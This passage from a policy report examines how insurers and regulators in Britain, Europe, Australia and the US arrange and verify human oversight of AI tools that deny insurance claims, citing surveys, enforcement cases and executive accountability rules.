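| Claims executive | Adjusters had the time and information to catch wrong denials, someone measured whether they did, and the department stopped using the update once the pattern was visible | Targets for speed alone, and complaints that nobody sorted by cause |
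| Technology executive | The contract required notice of updates, staff tested this one on old claims before using it, and they could return to the previous version | A supplier's assurance that nobody tested |
| Board | Directors decided how many wrong denials were tolerable, received figures that could reveal a problem and acted on them | Monthly reports that covered only speed and savings |

The claims executive could not use the adjusters' signatures as a defence, because the adjusters approved every wrong denial. A record of monthly audits would protect the executive much better, even if the audits had missed the errors by chance or a normally reliable manager had passed on the wrong figures.

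The case of Carlos Abarca is a useful precedent for technology executives. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed immediately, affecting all of TSB's branches and many of its customers, and the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023. According to ASFA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2025), a paper by the consultancy Deloitte for Australian pension funds, he had not adequately reassessed the supplier's ability to do the work or obtained enough assurance that it was ready. He had also left details and caveats out of his reports to the board.

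The PRA faulted Abarca for decisions he made while following the process for managing the change, not for lacking a proper process. A technology executive at the home insurer could likewise have an excellent policy on software updates and still be at fault for approving this one without enough scrutiny. The supplier in Abarca's case belonged to the same group as the bank, but that didn't excuse him.

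In Britain, only some of an insurer's directors, such as the chair, are senior managers, so the FCA would probably act against the insurer rather than against the other directors. In Australia, each director would have to account for their own conduct.

### Whether personal accountability changes conduct

No published study appears to have measured whether these regimes make insurers handle claims better. The British government concluded after ten years that several of its regime's statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. That conclusion concerns paperwork such as annual certificates, not personal accountability itself, and it rests partly on the views of firms, which would save money if the requirements were removed. Deloitte's paper is more positive and attributes the value of such regimes to better individual conduct and governance, but it offers no measurements.

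Enforcement has been rare. The FCA opened 52 cases between 2016 and September 2024. By April 2025, the two regulators had completed three cases for breaches of the rules specific to senior managers, with a fourth under appeal. One of the three was Abarca's. Another concerned a bank's chief executive who hadn't made clear who was responsible for checking links between borrowers, and the third concerned a chief executive who didn't tell the FCA about a tax fine. Deloitte suggests that there are few cases because a failure to take reasonable steps is hard to prove, and possibly also because the regime prevents misconduct. Both explanations could be true, and the number of cases alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

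None of the three cases involved an insurer or AI. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a mid-2026 article from the recruitment firm FD Capital, noted that no enforcement case had yet set a precedent for overseeing AI, and none appears to have followed since. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure. An executive who expects to change jobs within three years may not think much about a penalty that far off, although a ban would still apply at a new employer. Australia's deferred pay may be the stronger deterrent because the executive has money at stake from the start.

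### Systems that executives can't inspect

Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of how the rules could be unfair. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, but think the present rules don't settle the question. They add that a detailed examination of a supplier's "black box" may not be realistic.

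That is a good objection to punishing someone for failing to predict an unusual fault before launch, but it is much weaker once the tool is in use. With 10,000 claims a month, a 5% failure rate would harm 500 people in the first month. A claims executive can discover that without the source code, by auditing a random sample of the claim files the insurer already has. If a supplier's contract prevents even this, the executive can refuse to buy the product.

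The reasonable-steps standard already allows for some of the difficulty, because it judges what the executive did as well as the outcome. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the research favoured a close equivalent, process accountability. But regulators examine those steps after the harm, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. A clearer standard, set in advance, would make the regime fairer to executives and probably more effective for claimants.

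Without one, a nervous executive may choose whatever is easiest to document. For example, the executive might reject a model that makes fewer mistakes than the current staff, which leaves claimants with worse decisions, or add a second signature to every denial without giving anyone more time to read the file. The FCA's October warning about box-ticking makes that second signature a poor defence. A record of how many planted errors the reviewers caught would be much better.

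## What surveys and supervisors report about oversight in practice

British and European regulators have surveyed hundreds of financial firms about AI, and the firms usually say that people still make the important decisions. The surveys cover how firms say they arrange oversight, but no regulator appears to have published how many wrong denials insurers' reviewers catch.

### Agents in British financial firms

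The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed results come from them, according to Legal 500. About 84 of these firms (80%) had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only about two (2%) reported agents with broad autonomy.

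Few firms expected AI agents to take over the most serious decisions soon. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. An agent that settled a motor claim would be approving an outcome for a customer and initiating a payment.

The 2% figure is a poor guide to automated claims because agents are only one kind of automation. An insurer that pays small claims by fixed rules, with no person involved, could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents. The percentages also count firms, not decisions, so a firm whose agent decides 500,000 claims a year counts the same as one whose agent books meetings. AI use is very uneven across firms. The ten with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material.

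Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes that the survey was voluntary. Firms that have lost track of their AI tools have a reason not to take part, and their absence would make oversight look better than it is. The figures also combine insurers with banks and other firms, so they don't describe claims departments specifically.

### Approval before launch, monitoring after it

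Of the British respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Business leaders and executives usually carried formal responsibility for AI systems and their outputs. That fits the senior managers regime, but an insurer can name its claims director as responsible without ever telling the director how many claims were wrongly denied.

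Many firms also reported human approval. Lewis Silkin lists it with supplier checks and reviews before deployment, so it seems to mean that someone approves a tool before it goes live, not that an adjuster approves a denial. Ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Approval at launch could not have prevented the 2,000 wrong denials in the earlier example of the home insurer, because a supplier's update caused them after the tool went live.

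Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they built, but 24% had deep knowledge of those they bought. For the systems they bought, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and 54% said it was difficult to apply their model-risk principles to suppliers' models. Systems from outside suppliers now make up 53% of highly material systems, up from 35% in 2024.

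A supplier's assurance may be true and still not help a reviewer. Suppose a supplier tells a motor insurer that its photo tool prices 95% of repairs correctly. If one claim in seven is for hail damage, the tool could be pricing only about 70% of hail repairs correctly and 99% of the rest. An adjuster who knew this would check the hail claims more closely.

The insurer could find the weakness by running the tool on its own old claims, without understanding how the model works. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables similarly thought that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI. The 24% figure would therefore be less worrying if the other firms tested results carefully, but the survey's findings on monitoring suggest that many don't.

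### What European insurers told EIOPA

EIOPA's surveys cover only insurers, so they are closer to the subject. In its 2025 impact assessment, EIOPA wrote that insurers most often used AI with human oversight, although some systems could be highly automated. It gave no percentage for either.

EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) is more recent but covers only generative AI. Insurers described 957 uses, of which 84 (about 9%) involved agents. Most of these agents were at an early stage, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Examples already in use included chatbots that give customers information about claims and systems that summarise phone calls. Neither decides claims, but a bad summary can mislead the person who does. DLA Piper expects agents to spread in claims, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and fraud detection within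 three to five years.

The 9% can't be compared with the 80% in Britain, because EIOPA counted uses and the British regulators counted firms. EIOPA's answers are also older. It sent its questionnaire through national supervisors and accepted replies until 15 July 2025 (EIOPA, 2025).

In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, Mitton and Smith (2026) report that keeping a human in the loop "remains a core principle" for these insurers, which are reluctant to let AI agents act freely, particularly with customers. The insurers' controls include logging prompts and outputs and checking outputs for consistency. A consistency check can reveal that a tool reads the same invoice as €400 one day and €4,000 the next, but not that it makes the same mistake every time.

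About half of the insurers surveyed (49%) had a policy specifically for AI, up from a quarter in 2023. Among those using generative AI, almost 70% had one. About 65% of the insurers used generative AI, so roughly one in five used it without such a policy, though some of these may have covered it in their general rules. DLA Piper adds that far fewer insurers had a comprehensive system of AI governance, and that many were short of skilled staff.

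That shortage seems at odds with the "strong human oversight" that EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, saw in the results, as quoted by EIOPA. Her description relies on insurers' own answers to a survey they received through their supervisors, which gave them an obvious reason to describe their oversight generously.

### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Three health insurers could all say honestly that they keep a human in the loop:

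- At one, a nurse reads the surgeon's letter and decides how much rehabilitation the patient needs before seeing the software's prediction.
- At another, a nurse reads only an AI summary and confirms the prediction in 40 seconds.
- At the last, software ends the patient's cover, and a manager reads 50 of the letters at the end of each month.

European data-protection law would treat these arrangements very differently, and the patients would probably get different results.

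The answer is still somewhat useful because it commits the insurer to a statement that a supervisor can check, for example by asking for the reviewer's name and the computer access records for 20 recent denials. Without such a check, the answer shows only that the insurer says a person has a role somewhere in the process. Other common answers have similar gaps.

| What the insurer reports | What this supports, if true | What a supervisor would still need |
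|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Someone has to act before a denial takes effect | What the reviewer opened, the time available and the share of planted errors corrected |
| The firm has an AI policy | Management has considered the risks | Evidence that claims staff can follow it with their present caseload |
| An executive is accountable | There is someone to question after a failure | The figures on wrong denials that reach that executive |
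| The supplier has given assurances | The insurer may have a claim under the contract | Results from a test on the insurer's own claims |
| The firm monitors the tool | Someone looks at results after launch | Whether the checks include denials that reviewers upheld |

### What Australian supervisors found

In late 2025, APRA examined how selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (who run pension funds) were using AI. In a letter published on 30 April, APRA (2026) warned that governance, risk management, assurance and operational resilience were not keeping pace with the use of AI, and called for a "step-change".

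Therese McCarthy Hockey, an APRA member, said firms should close the gap between the power of the AI they use and their ability to monitor and control it, according to Insurance News. APRA does not plan to add requirements. But Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance* (2026) describes minimum expectations for governance, information security, suppliers, assurance and boards' understanding of AI, and says boards must improve their technical knowledge.

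According to Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) in *APRA's AI letter*, the letter contains APRA's first published expectations about AI for boards and accountable executives. They add that APRA could take enforcement action against firms that don't manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. After a failure, an Australian claims executive will now find it harder to argue that nobody expected the department to monitor its software.

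ASIC followed with an open letter on 8 May, asking boards and executives for "urgency, focus, and accountability", as quoted in Insurance Business' *Regulators declare insurers' AI governance dangerously inadequate*. The letter seems to have been mainly about cyber risk, so it is weak evidence about how people review claims.

APRA's conclusions are much less favourable than the accounts European insurers gave EIOPA. Some of the difference may come from the choice of firms, since APRA selected large ones and included banks and pension funds. Its findings therefore don't show how common weaknesses are among insurers. A supervisor that wants firms to improve also has a reason to dwell on their weaknesses.

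But both accounts could be accurate. A committee can write an AI policy in a few months, while monitoring a claims tool takes staff and data for as long as the insurer uses it. This explanation fits the British firms' own answers, since nearly all had policies and fewer had regular monitoring. It also fits the FCA's October examples of firms that launched tools before deciding who would govern them.

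Firms and supervisors disagree less about the facts of policies and monitoring than about whether the arrangements are good enough. But no supervisor appears to have published a test of the claim that human oversight of individual decisions is strong.

### The American evaluation pilot

American state regulators are testing a more searching set of questions. The pilot was to run from March to September 2026 and inform how regulators examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The aims are to help insurers explain how they govern AI and to help regulators understand how insurers use it, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

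Bressler's *Technological advancements are top of mind at the NAIC* (2026) reports that the participating states generally questioned insurers based in their own state, and that their regulators conferred every week. This could produce better evidence than an ordinary survey because examiners can ask follow-up questions. For example, if an insurer says that a nurse reviews every denial, an examiner can ask how many denials each nurse reviewed on a given day.

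Insurers' trade groups objected to the plan in a joint letter in December 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* lists their concerns, including that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration and could apparently lead to penalties for negative findings.

The objection about penalties deserves some weight even from someone who cares only about claimants. If an insurer tests its reviewers and learns that they miss 70% of wrong denials, it has a damaging figure to disclose that it could have avoided by not testing. Full immunity would go too far, because an insurer could admit a serious fault and still leave its customers unpaid. Regulators could instead treat an insurer more leniently if it found the errors itself and reopened the affected claims.

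No findings about human review appear to have been published from the pilot so far. The working group planned to finish the company surveys by 30 September and invite comments on a new version of the tool that month. Monitaur's blog post *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) reports that the tool has been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and that regulators planned to refine it in September and October.

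### What adjusters' own accounts could add

The British and European surveys questioned firms, not the adjusters and nurses who review claims. Reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, may not fill that gap, even if, hypothetically, 98% of the adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative.

That wouldn't mean that 98% of adjusters disliked AI, because people on such a site choose whether to post and whether to bring up AI. An adjuster who spends every afternoon correcting a photo tool has a reason to write about it, but one whose tool works well may never think to mention it.

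The effect can be large. If half of all adjusters disliked their AI tools and were 49 times as likely as the others to post about AI, 98% of the reviews would be negative. For the same result, adjusters who disliked the tools would have to be 196 times as likely to post if they made up 20% of the total, and about 12 times as likely if they made up 80%. A ratio of 12 is easier to believe than one of 196, so the reviews would be some evidence that dislike was common, but not of how common, because nobody would know the real ratio.

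The reasons for the complaints would matter more than their number. An adjuster who writes that the software misprices roofs and that nobody is allowed to change its estimate is describing a failure of oversight. A complaint that the company bought AI and cut the team is about jobs, although a smaller team may also have less time for each file.

Nor would dislike reveal which mistakes an adjuster makes, since someone who resents the tool may still accept its proposals to meet a quota.

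An executive and an adjuster at the same insurer could honestly give opposite accounts of human oversight. The executive might know that the procedure lets adjusters change any estimate, while the adjuster might know that a change takes 20 minutes of paperwork and the daily target allows six minutes a claim.

A regulator could avoid much of the selection problem by drawing a random sample of reviewers from insurers' staff lists and questioning them in confidence. Some might still decline, but the regulator would know how many. The questions should cover specific events, such as how long the reviewer spent on the last denial, whether the original documents were available, and what happened the last time the reviewer disagreed with the software. The regulator could then compare the replies with the insurer's reports and computer records.
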